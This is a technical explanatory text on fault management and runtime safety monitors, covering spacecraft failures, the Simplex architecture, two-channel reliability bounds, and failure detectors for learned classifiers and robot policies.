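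NASA held a workshop on fault management in New Orleans in April 2008. All the participants agreed that their projects had underestimated fault management from the start. They had no established measure of how complex a fault management system is, so they could not easily estimate its cost or how much a new mission requirement would add.

Most of the extra cost appeared late. Newhouse and colleagues explain that teams often assign fault management to the engineers of each subsystem and leave the test team to combine the parts. Teams then discover problems shortly before launch. Quick repairs complicate the system and can create new interactions between checks and responses, which need further tests. One project team called this cycle a "death spiral".

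Testing also grows faster than the system, because any two monitors can interact and each pair might need a test. Ten monitors form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. A planetary mission often can't delay its launch to allow time for those tests, so managers assign more people instead.

The rush can make checks less useful as well as increase their cost. On one mission, test data pointed to the cause of a problem that later occurred in flight, but the team had no time to analyse the data in detail. On another, a longer test could have revealed the cause of a problem in flight. Time pressure also led one team to skip the normal recovery procedure after a fault so that it could resume observations sooner. The recovery was incomplete, and the mission lost more observing time than the shortcut was meant to save.

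Reusing an older system did not reliably save money. Some projects inherited fault management that was too complicated for the new mission, and one had to add redundancy that the old design lacked. The workshop concluded that such systems mostly cannot be inherited. Ariane 5, which was not one of NASA's cases, is a good example because it inherited both an unnecessary function and a reason for leaving a variable unprotected.

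More sophisticated software has not easily solved the problem either. Livingstone, a program that diagnosed faults by comparing a spacecraft's behaviour with a model of it, flew as an experiment on NASA's Deep Space 1 and Earth Observer 1. According to *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, a cost-benefit analysis by people who had worked on those experiments, no spacecraft project went on to use it in operations.

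It is harder to say how much of NASA's extra cost was avoidable. Workshop participants blamed a lack of emphasis and discipline more than any limit of technology, and the missions' cost growth came from decisions made during early planning. Fesq (2011) notes in *The Development of NASA's Fault Management Handbook* that teams often dealt with faults only after the normal design was fairly stable, by patching it. Starting earlier would probably have made fault management cheaper, but it would also have raised the original budgets, because much of the work was necessary and the teams had not planned for it.

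### Choosing checks without hindsight

Investigators start with a loss and work back to the check that would have prevented it, but the designers had to choose among all the checks they might have written. Lions notes that reviews in a programme the size of Ariane 5 successfully deal with thousands of problems and potential failures, and that design errors of this type are not easy to find.

Suppose a team has 1,000 possible checks, each of which takes two days to write and test, and only one of them will prevent a loss. Completing the full list would take one engineer 2,000 working days, or about nine years, although after the accident the team would appear to have skipped only two days of work. A team that worked through the list in random order would spend about 1,000 days on average before it reached the right check. Each new check could also introduce errors, as the programming experiments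 showed.

The designers in these three cases had some basis for choosing what to check, however. The Ariane developers had already reduced their list to seven variables, and they could have compared the last three with the new rocket's trajectory. ispace knew it had moved the landing from a plain to a crater. Both teams relied on an assumption that had been reasonable until a known change made it false. Reviewing old assumptions after such a change is much less work than checking everything. The Ariane board recommended that the project identify the assumptions in its flight software about the values it received.

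This would have helped less with Schiaparelli, whose designers misjudged the parachute from the beginning. It would have been more useful there to look at actions the lander could not reverse, such as releasing the parachute. A designer can ask what would happen if the altitude that triggers the release were wrong, and add a test for negative altitude, without predicting the cause of the error or knowing anything about supersonic parachutes.

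The other two losses also involved a step that the system could not reverse or had no rule for reversing. Ariane's inertial units could not restart in flight, because recalculating the rocket's orientation after a shutdown is too difficult, and the Moon lander never resumed using its altimeter. A spacecraft has far fewer such steps than variables, so it is sensible to focus a limited set of checks on them. These checks must be reliable too, since one that wrongly stops a lander from releasing its parachute may also cause a crash.

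Three losses can't show how often this approach would work, because boards of inquiry investigate crashes, and official reports seldom cover a filter that rejects a bad reading and saves a landing. A safe landing can also hide bad checks. Tolker-Nielsen remarks that if the sensor's flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, probably nobody would ever have identified the other weaknesses in Schiaparelli's design.

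## A simple monitor beside a complex controller

None of the three spacecraft had a safe alternative ready when its software registered an error. The *Simplex architecture* has one built in. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but nobody has proved safe, with a simpler backup that engineers have verified. A monitor tracks the system's state and switches to the backup while the backup can still recover the system. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, give *runtime assurance* as another name for the technique.

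Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). They now also use it to contain learned controllers.

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, give the Boeing 777 airliner as an example. Its complex controller delivers highly optimised behaviour over a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller runs at the same time, using the control laws of the older 747, and keeps the aircraft within the 747's envelope, the range of conditions in which that design flies safely.

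The 777 has a complex and a simple way of controlling the same aircraft, but it isn't a pure case of a separate backup that takes over at a calculated boundary. Air Facts Journal describes a secondary mode in which the same flight computers as in normal operation process the data in a simplified way, for example after they receive unreliable air data. If all of those computers fail or the pilots disconnect them, the aircraft reverts to a direct mode that works without them.

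### Where the switch acts

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller at the edge of the *recovery region*, the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system within its limits. If the monitor waits until the system reaches a safety limit, it acts too late. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on an article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, Foo compares waiting that long to stopping a car just before it hits a wall.

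Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second, its backup controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and the monitor checks its state ten times a second. The robot needs 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop and may travel another 0.2 metres before the next check, so the monitor must switch to the backup 2.2 metres from the wall. At half the speed, 0.6 metres is enough. The recovery region here consists of all the safe combinations of speed and distance.

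Most systems have more than two variables. Sha's method treats each limit, such as a maximum engine speed, as a flat boundary and finds the largest ellipsoid that fits inside them all. The ellipsoid comes from a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that never increases while the backup is in control. A system that starts inside the ellipsoid therefore can't leave it and gradually settles at its target. The method requires a good mathematical model of the system. Chemical plants often lack one, so their engineers may have to find the region by experiment.

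### Why only the small part needs expensive assurance

Jackson and colleagues report that NASA's flight software has cost more than $1,000 a line, compared with $10 to $50 for conventional software. Mathematical proof also takes a lot of work. The proof for seL4, an operating-system core of about 10,000 lines, is about 200,000 lines long and took 25 to 30 person-years.

Writing a 100,000-line controller conventionally, at $30 a line, would cost $3 million. At NASA's price of $1,000 a line, it would cost $100 million. If a monitor and backup totalling 2,000 lines can keep the system safe, a team could write only those lines at NASA's price, for $2 million, and the controller conventionally, for a total of $5 million. This saving depends on keeping the monitor and backup separate from the controller. If a fault in the controller could corrupt the monitor's memory, for example, the team would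 have to verify the controller too.

Sha also considers how to divide a fixed budget. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, course slides based on his own, assume that complexity breeds bugs, that the last few bugs take the most effort to find, and that every budget is finite. A formula that fits these assumptions is

Reliability = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is the complexity of a program, E is the effort spent on it, t is the length of the mission and k is a constant. The table sets kt to 1 and the complexity of a full program to 1. It also assumes that programs fail independently and that the voting or switching never goes wrong.

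| How the team spends its effort | Reliability with 10 units | Reliability with 30 units |
|---|---|---|
| One complex program | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| Three complex programs with majority voting | 83.3% | 97.5% |
| 90% on a complex program, 10% on a backup a tenth as complex | 99.0% | 99.9% |

With the smaller budget, voting does worse than a single program because each version gets only a third of the effort. The simple backup does much better because it needs little effort to become reliable. However, the last row counts a mission as successful even if only the backup works, and the backup may keep the system safe without finishing the task. The formula also just expresses the assumptions in a simple form and wasn't fitted to data from real projects.

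The Illinois slides illustrate the idea with a student who has to write a sorting program. He can certainly write bubble sort, which is slow, but has only a 50 percent chance of getting the faster quick sort right. Sha would run quick sort first and pass the result to bubble sort, which needs only one pass if the list is already in order and corrects the order if it isn't. But bubble sort can't restore a number that a faulty quick sort has deleted, so the student would also need to keep the original list and check that nothing is missing.

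A working backup also reduces the loss from each alarm. Suppose the charger robot continued slowly under a backup instead of stopping, and this cut the loss for a detected failure from 100 units to 30 and for a false alarm from 20 to 5. At a failure rate of 5 percent, the example monitor's loss would fall from 14.95 to 11.44 units a task.

### Multiplying a failure probability by a doubt

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how a very simple part can strengthen a claim that the whole system is safe. Their work began with the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either a primary or a secondary system can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than one in a thousand *demands*, the occasions when the reactor needs to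 shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand. Littlewood and Rushby call the simple channel *perfect* if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. Let pB be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. There are four possible combinations, since the complex channel either fails or does not and the simple channel is either perfect or imperfect.

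| Complex channel on this demand | Simple channel | Does the system fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Perfect | No |
| Works | Imperfect | No |
| Fails | Perfect | No |
| Fails | Imperfect | Possibly |

The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect, so the probability of a system failure is at most the probability of that combination. Littlewood and Rushby get this bound by assuming the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

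Whether the simple channel is perfect doesn't change from one demand to the next. Once pA is known, an imperfection in the simple channel therefore gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail on this particular demand. The two events are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

Probability of system failure ≤ pA × pB

If the complex channel fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1 percent chance that the simple channel is imperfect, the bound is 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one failure in a million demands.

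Two ordinary failure probabilities can't be multiplied in this way, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of demands are hard, and each of two channels independently fails on 1 percent of the hard demands and on none of the easy ones. Each channel then fails on 0.0001 of all demands, and multiplying the two figures gives one joint failure in 100 million demands. But both channels fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the hard demands. Since only one demand in a hundred is hard, they fail together once in a million demands, which is a hundred times as often as the multiplication predicts.

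The correct formula for two ordinary channels adds a covariance, which measures how much they tend to fail on the same demands. Engineers rarely know its value. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) makes the same correction for systems that combine several software agents.

The bound also makes it easier to collect evidence. According to Littlewood and Rushby, testing can support a failure probability down to about one in 10,000. At 95 percent confidence, that takes about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure. Showing a probability of one in a million by testing alone would take about 3 million demands. With a possibly perfect simple channel, the team can stop testing the complex channel after 30,000 demands and put the remaining effort into analysing the simple one.

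### How sure the assessors are

Assessors never know pA and pB exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If the complex channel fails in a test, for example, they may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Suppose they think it equally likely that pA is 0.0002 and pB is 0.02 or that both are zero. The averages are still 0.0001 and 0.01, but the average of the product is two in a million instead of one in a million.

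Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a separate probability, C, that a shared fault makes both channels fail. Because C is small, the bound is approximately

Probability of system failure ≤ C + pA × pB

They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for C, which is also the recommended limit for claims about common faults in British civil nuclear systems. With this value, the bound in the example above rises from 1 to 11 failures per million demands. Making the complex channel ten times as reliable would then reduce the bound only to 10.1, while halving C would reduce it to 6. Once the two channels are this good, further effort should go to the requirements and equipment they share.

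Littlewood and Povyakalo offer another method, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95 percent confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90 percent confident that pB is below 0.0001, they can be 85 percent confident that the system's failure probability is below 0.00000001. The method works even if their doubts are linked, but it gives a confidence level instead of an expected failure rate.

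The least well-supported number is pB. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed channel, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. A single failure in the final tests also disproves perfection, and the team then has to replace the channel. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the work to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

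### Alarms that nobody needed

A reactor's safety channels wait for a demand, but a controller in an aircraft works all the time while a monitor checks it. Littlewood and Rushby adapt their bound to this arrangement and include unneeded alarms. With L and F for the costs of an undetected failure and a false alarm, as in the loss formula, their result is

Risk per hour ≤ L(M + fA × pB) + F(N + fB × qB)

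Here fA is the controller's hourly failure rate, and pB is the probability that the monitor has a fault that makes it miss failures. qB is the probability that the monitor has a fault that causes unneeded alarms, and fB is the hourly rate of those alarms if it does. M and N cover failures and alarms that come from shared parts such as sensors.

The first half of the formula is easy to keep small because the controller seldom fails. Littlewood and Rushby consider a pB of 0.001 enough for a large reduction in risk. A reliable controller doesn't reduce the second half, because the monitor can raise a false alarm on its own. If such an alarm is dangerous, qB may have to be as low as one in a million, though it can be higher if tests show that fB is small.

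In 1997, a monitor's unneeded response nearly contributed to a crash. American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, had stalled and was rolling quickly. The monitor was designed to take any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign that a data connection had failed, so it triggered a reset that blanked the main instruments while the pilots were trying to recover. It worked as specified but, like the altitude filter on ispace's lander, rejected a correct measurement because its designers had not expected the real conditions.

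Avoiding unneeded alarms can also go too far. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled the fuel pumps could no longer send its commands. A separate component monitored the tanks for low fuel, but the warning system ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to prevent false alarms. They suggest instead monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

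The division of effort can be very uneven when the monitor has a suitable condition to check. Littlewood and Rushby cite aircraft guidelines that allow a system needing Level A assurance, the highest level, to combine a Level C controller with a Level A monitor.

### When training the controller weakens the monitor

In the loss formula, the failure rate and the detection rate are independent. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested how a monitor's detection rate changes as a learned controller improves.

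The controller is a neural network trained by trial and error to drive a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The monitor has no learned parts. It uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, to track objects in front of the car and estimate how fast the car is approaching them. If a collision is imminent, the monitor applies the brakes. The controller doesn't use the LiDAR.

The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and tested each version on the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The car first drove each trip without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the trip with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, so it could prevent crashes but not cause them.

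The table averages the results over the four traffic levels.

| Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.256 |
| C2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.154 |
| C3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.217 |
| C4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.206 |
| C5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.174 |

The monitor reduced crashes at every stage. Without it, C5 crashed 31 percent less often than C2, but when both had the monitor, C5 crashed 13 percent more often. With twice the usual number of vehicles on the road, C5 crashed 26 percent less often than C2 without the monitor and 18 percent more often with it. A team that measured the monitor's detection rate with C2 and assumed the same rate for C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39 percent below the actual rate.

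The same reversal could occur at lower failure rates. Suppose training cuts the share of tasks with a hazard from 0.01 to 0.005, while the share of hazards that the monitor misses rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The accident rate then rises from 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.0015 per task.

The detection rate can fall without causing more accidents. In 10,000 tasks, the old controller creates 100 hazards and the monitor misses 10. If training removed only hazards that the monitor would have caught, the detection rate would fall but there would still be 10 accidents. The new controller has 15 accidents, so it must also create more hazards that the monitor can't handle. For example, a car might learn to pass closer to obstacles at higher speed, leaving the monitor too little time to brake.

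The total loss from hazards can also fall when there are more accidents. If an undetected failure causes a loss of 1,000 units and a detected one 100, the total falls slightly, from 1.90 to 1.85 units a task, because the monitor intervenes less often. If an undetected failure causes a loss of 10,000 units, the total rises from 10.9 to 15.35.

Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. They followed a single training run, and the car was still very unsafe when it ended: C5 on its own crashed about once every 2.4 kilometres. They also left out crashes caused by the monitor, which made the monitor look better than it might be on a road, where sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision.

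Littlewood and Rushby's bound still holds, but it doesn't help here. The LiDAR monitor missed at least about a quarter of the hazards, so it is certainly imperfect. This makes pB 1 and reduces the bound to the controller's own failure rate. An imperfect monitor's detection rate depends on the controller it is paired with, whereas a perfect monitor would remain perfect however the controller changed.

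Terrosi and colleagues therefore advise teams to reassess the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part. This is much more work than testing them separately. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car has fewer than one accident per million kilometres, a team has to drive it about 3 million kilometres without an accident. If the team could test the controller and monitor separately and multiply the results, it could make the same claim with 90 percent confidence after only about 3,000 kilometres without a hazard and 3,000 staged hazards without a miss. Teams should therefore include the joint retest, as well as the training, when they estimate the work needed to update a learned controller.

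### Requirements a backup can enforce

Abate and colleagues limit their method to *safety properties*, requirements whose violation always becomes evident after a finite time. "Never hit a wall" is a safety property, but "eventually reach the charger" is not, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet might still do so. To guarantee arrival, the backup would have to be able to complete the task itself, and it would probably no longer be simple. Simplex can prevent collisions in the charger maze, but it would do little to help a robot that gets lost.

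The backup also needs a safe state it can reach. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Littlewood and Rushby therefore consider their two-channel arrangement best suited to systems with a safe state, such as a reactor that can shut down. In a system that must keep running, an alarm only replaces a malfunction with a loss of function, so something else has to take over, and Schiaparelli had no such alternative.

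### Inputs the monitor can trust

Simplex was designed on the assumption that the controller is the hardest part to get right. Jackson and colleagues argue that in a self-driving car, interpreting the sensor data is harder. If a verified backup gets its map of obstacles from an unverified neural network, the backup's safety still depends on that network.

Jackson and colleagues considered giving the monitor its own simplified perception but concluded that this wouldn't work. A monitor should be *verifiable* (simple enough to prove correct), *tolerant* (it doesn't intervene without need) and *sensitive* (it prevents accidents in a wide range of conditions). They think a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can have only two of these properties.

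A LiDAR registers snowflakes as nearby objects, so a monitor that brakes when 10 percent of its measurements are too close may stop for snow on an empty road. It may also miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10 percent of the view. A threshold of 90 percent would avoid most of the unneeded stops but miss far more obstacles. Software that distinguishes snow from solid objects could solve the problem but would make the monitor too complex to verify.

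Jackson and colleagues propose that the controller should do the difficult work and send the monitor evidence that its next action is safe. In snow, for example, the controller removes the measured points it attributes to snowflakes and sends the rest. The sensor digitally signs the points so that the controller can't alter them. The monitor then checks that every remaining point is beyond the stopping distance and that the points are close enough together to leave no room for an obstacle above a certain size. If the controller mistakes a branch for snow and removes its points, this leaves a gap, and the monitor rejects the evidence.

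The monitor took 32 lines of code, and the controller's side took 2,162. Most of the latter belong to two general-purpose libraries, and only 98 were specific to producing the evidence. The difference therefore measures how much code the team doesn't have to verify, not how much it avoided writing. The team proved the monitor correct by hand and tested the system on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches.

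The monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it may miss a tall but very thin object. A fault in the controller can also stop the car on a clear road by producing poor evidence. The approach is least suited to a single network that turns images directly into steering, like the controller in Terrosi and colleagues' study, because such a network doesn't produce reasons that a monitor could check.

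Separate sensors are another way to address the problem. They protect against a faulty camera, but Terrosi and colleagues' monitor had a separate sensor and still missed many hazards, so independent sensing doesn't remove the need for good perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that learned components tend to share faults, so running copies of them adds little protection. It applies Simplex to perception, with a learned model and a safety component working together. Measuring how well a monitor detects errors in learned perception is a separate problem.

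### The cost of a cautious boundary

A monitor that switches too early keeps the system safe but prevents it from doing its job well. Suppose engineers can prove only that the robot from the braking example brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, although it normally brakes twice as hard. The monitor must then switch 4.2 metres from a wall instead of 2.2. To get within 2.2 metres, the robot would have to slow from 2 to about 1.4 metres per second.

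Sha expected the backup to restrict the complex controller little because, according to Foo's summary, the backup can generally keep the system stable over a wider range. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) see a greater problem, because the region that engineers can certify for a backup limits what the complex controller may do. They use several backups for a mobile robot, determine the safe region for the current conditions while the robot is running, and switch between backups to help it recover. In their tests, the system remained safe when they introduced faults and when the main controller was a model trained to imitate recorded behaviour. However, engineers must verify each additional backup, so the wider region takes more engineering effort.

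Abate and colleagues save some of that effort by using more computation. Their monitor lets the complex controller leave the backup's region if the controller first supplies a series of actions that leads back. At every step, the monitor simulates those actions and stores the last series that worked. If the controller can't supply a new series that works, the system follows the stored actions back and the backup takes over permanently. This switch is safe, but one brief fault could end a long mission's useful work.

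Another way to reduce unneeded switches is to let the backup pass some information to the complex controller, as an earlier design called Neural Simplex does. This might have a drawback if the complex controller is still learning. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training a controller on the monitor's alerts would make the controller safer but further reduce the monitor's detection rate.

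Recent work on learned controllers treats Simplex as an addition to testing and verification. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for as long as realistic learned systems cannot be completely verified. It proposes taking the monitor's thresholds from tests and the conditions the monitor enforces from verification, so some of the work on the monitor uses results that the team needs anyway.

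The problem is harder when several controllers affect one another. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a survey on automated control of communication networks, describes a version of Simplex in which each controller has its own monitor. A team then has to show that the controllers are safe together as well as individually. For instance, two robots might each have enough room to brake for a wall, but not enough if they drive towards each other.

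## Confidence scores and purpose-built failure detectors

The monitors in a Simplex system test conditions that engineers can write down, such as a distance or a roll rate. They can't specify what every picture of a pedestrian looks like, so a learned model that recognises pedestrians needs a different kind of self-check. The easiest is the confidence score the model already produces. Reading it takes a line or two of code and almost no computation, so a separate detector has to do clearly better to be worth building.

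### The highest class probability

An image classifier calculates a raw score for each class, then converts the raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual conversion, *softmax*, raises the number e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total. Suppose an image gets a raw score of 4 for "ape", 2 for "bear" and 1 for "dog". The powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so softmax gives about 84, 11 and 4 percent. The highest percentage, 84, is the confidence score.

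A system can apply Chow's reject rule to this score as if it were the true probability, but the two can differ widely. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes softmax as a normalisation technique that often yields overconfident predictions. The classifier in the example suggests why, since it has to divide 100 percent among three animals even when shown a house number. Softmax also ignores the general level of the raw scores, so 5, 3 and 2 give the same percentages as 4, 2 and 1, although a low level might indicate an unfamiliar image.

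Overconfidence alone doesn't make the score useless, as long as it still ranks wrong answers below right ones.

### What the elaborate detectors examine

Ferreira and colleagues sort the alternatives by where they connect to the model. The table condenses their main families.

| Detector | What it examines | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs or several models | Whether the answers agree | Multiplies the computation |
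| Built-in rejection | A "refuse" option that the model learns along with its task | Any change to the monitor means retraining the model |
| Input monitor | Whether the image resembles the training images | Knows little about where the model makes mistakes |
| Internal monitor | Activity in the model's hidden layers | No accepted guidelines on which layer to use |
| Consistency check | Whether successive outputs fit together, for example an object that flickers in and out of a video | Mostly suits object detection |
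| Second sensor | Whether LiDAR or another camera agrees | Little help with purely semantic tasks such as classification |

The survey also covers monitors that use expert knowledge of one application. These can be effective, but each new model takes considerable expert effort, and they seem to raise more false alarms.

Ferreira and colleagues don't say which approach is best, because they consider the experimental results too contradictory for firm conclusions. They cite an earlier test in which several methods did badly despite good results in the original papers.

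### How the simple score ranked

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) had already pointed to this problem in a large comparison, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They tested the simple score against methods from four research fields that had rarely compared their results. They trained classifiers on six image collections, including wildlife photographs, biomedical images and the small everyday pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then tested the classifiers on similar images, images corrupted with noise or in other ways, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes.

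Their measure is the error rate among the answers the system accepts, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose a classifier answers four images and gets one wrong. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the error rate is 0 when the system accepts the top one, two or three answers and 25 percent when it accepts all four. The average is 6.25 percent. If the wrong answer has the third-highest confidence, the average rises to 14.6 percent. Unlike an AUC, this measure also improves when the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

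The table gives results for a conventional image network trained on CIFAR-100. The last column shows results on a mix of familiar images and images of unknown classes from Tiny ImageNet.

| Score | Similar images | Corrupted images | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 7.0% | 28.9% | 32.1% |
| Highest raw score | 8.8% | 31.2% | 27.0% |
| Average of 50 runs with parts of the network switched off | 6.7% | 26.9% | 31.8% |
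| ConfidNet, a trained add-on that estimates confidence | 7.3% | 29.0% | 28.5% |

No method from the literature beat the simple score across the whole range of tests. The simple score was the best or close to it on everything except unknown classes, at least if we include the version that averages 50 runs. That version takes a lot of computation, and in this example it lowers the error rate on similar images by only 0.3 percentage points.

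Some detectors did beat the simple score on particular sets of images. On the biomedical images, a method called DeepGamblers, which learns when to withhold a prediction, cut the average error rate from 1.0 to 0.4 percent. On an unfamiliar variety of the same images, its error rate was 21.8 percent, compared with 14.3 percent for the simple score. A team that had tested only on familiar images would have picked DeepGamblers, the worse choice for unfamiliar ones. ConfidNet beat the simple score on both sets of biomedical images but more than doubled the error rate on the wildlife photographs.

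ConfidNet also shows that better error detection doesn't always come with a more accurate classifier. On CIFAR-100, it separates right from wrong answers better than the 50-run method, as its developers had claimed, so an AUC would have favoured it. But training for the 50-run method also makes the classifier more accurate, so fewer wrong answers get through with that method.

A very confident classifier can produce percentages so close to 100 that the computer rounds them all to exactly 100, which erases the ranking among them. Jaeger and colleagues got the easiest improvement in their study by calculating softmax with 64-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones, which raised the AUC of one CIFAR-10 classifier from 0.86 to 0.95. Before building a detector, a team should check that rounding hasn't erased the differences between its confidence scores.

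These results are from 2022, partly from small networks, and the ranking could differ for newer models. The weakness with unknown classes, however, follows from how softmax works. The highest raw score did better on unknown classes and takes just as little computation to read, but it did worse on familiar images, so a team has to know which kind of failure it expects.

As with the charger robot's anomaly alarm, recognising unfamiliar conditions is different from predicting failure. Ferreira and colleagues report that methods based on adjusted softmax scores look promising at detecting altered or unfamiliar images but seem to do worse at finding errors.

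### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A correct alarm can still fail to make the system safer. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore measure what happens to the system after the alarm. They use three quantities, each averaged over a set of test situations:

Safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

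Residual hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor

Availability cost = mission progress without the monitor − mission progress with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. In the simplest case, where every prediction is either right or wrong and all errors are equally bad, the three quantities are pd, p(1 − d) and (1 − p)a in the notation of the loss formula. The expected loss per task is then pdS + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)aF.

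This conversion can reveal that a monitor is useless. In one demonstration, Guerin and colleagues monitored a CIFAR-10 classifier by looking for unusual activity in one of its hidden layers. The safety gain was 0.074, the residual hazard 0.251 and the availability cost 0.154. The first two add up to the classifier's error rate, 32.5 percent, so the monitor caught 0.074/0.325 = 23 percent of the errors. It also rejected 0.154/0.675 = 23 percent of the correct answers, so rejecting 23 percent of the images at random would have worked equally well. The safety gain alone makes the monitor look beneficial, though the researchers built it to illustrate the measures, not to perform well.

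Their drone example shows how much the result depends on the fallback. A drone over a city has lost track of its position and must land. A learned model labels every pixel of a low-resolution camera image with a category such as road, building or tree, and the software proposes circular landing areas that contain no road or building. The monitor checks these areas again at full resolution and rejects any in which it finds a forbidden pixel. If no area is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

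Guerin and colleagues tested this on 420 images, consisting of 70 originals and five altered versions of each, for example with fog or motion blur. They left out availability cost because an emergency landing's only mission is to keep people safe.

| What they evaluated | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Share of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each proposed area separately | 0.805 | 0.195 | 80.5% |
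| The place where the drone lands | 0.108 | 0.212 | 34% |

The first evaluation credits the monitor for every dangerous area it rejects and leaves out the good areas it rejects by mistake. The second gives each landing place a score of 0 if it contains a road or building, and otherwise a score that rises towards 1 as the remaining hazard falls. If the software has found a lawn with a score of 0.9, but the monitor wrongly rejects it and the parachute brings the drone down on a road, the safety gain for that image is −0.9. A false alarm here endangers people on the ground, so the false-alarm cost F could be nearly as large as the cost of a missed failure. Replacing the parachute with a better last resort might improve safety more than improving the detector.

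In another example, a simulated car brakes for a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. Its monitor checks for poor image contrast and for objects that appear implausibly suddenly. The monitor had a low availability cost of 0.065 when measured by the detection errors it caught, but its effect on the car's driving was much larger. Without the monitor, accidents occurred in 15 percent of the runs. The monitor prevented half of them but reduced driving time by 80 percent, a loss of nearly 11 runs' worth of driving for each accident prevented. The simulation exaggerates this loss because the car never sets off again after an emergency stop and the researchers deliberately disturbed the camera images, but few owners would keep a monitor like this switched on even allowing for that.

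None of the three formulas includes engineering effort or computation. Ferreira and colleagues say an evaluation should also cover execution time and hardware limits, but they don't include the hours needed to build the monitor. A team comparing a confidence score that took no extra work with a detector that took three months to build would have to account for that difference itself.

### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

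A robot's *policy* is the part that turns what the robot senses into movements. *Vision-language-action models* are learned policies that follow written instructions, such as "put the pot on the stove". According to *SAFE* (2025), they succeed on 80 to 90 percent of tasks they have trained on but only 30 to 60 percent of new ones.

At a success rate of 50 percent, with the values from the earlier example, the expected loss is 140.5 units a task with the example monitor and 60 if a person steps in every time. A robot with this success rate needs a better policy before it needs a better monitor, unless its failures do little damage.

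Some of these models build each movement from *tokens*, small units of output that each have a probability. The probability of the least likely token is a readily available confidence score. The researchers compared it with other scores on tasks that the detectors had not been trained on. The table gives the AUC for four combinations of policy and simulated test.

| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv |
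|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely token | 0.54 | 0.69 | not available | not available |
| Disagreement among ten sampled movements | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Distance to stored successes and failures | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Small trained network | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

OpenVLA's own confidence score is barely better than guessing at detecting failures, probably because it reflects how sure the model is of its next movement. An image classifier's whole task is to give an answer, but a robot can be sure of how to move its gripper to the stove and not notice that it has dropped the pot.

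*SAFE* proposes the small trained network, which computes a failure score from the policy's internal activity in less than a millisecond. By comparison, sampling ten movements made the two π0 policies 1.5 and 2.2 times slower. The trained network beats the free score by 11 to 20 percentage points, which is probably worth having.

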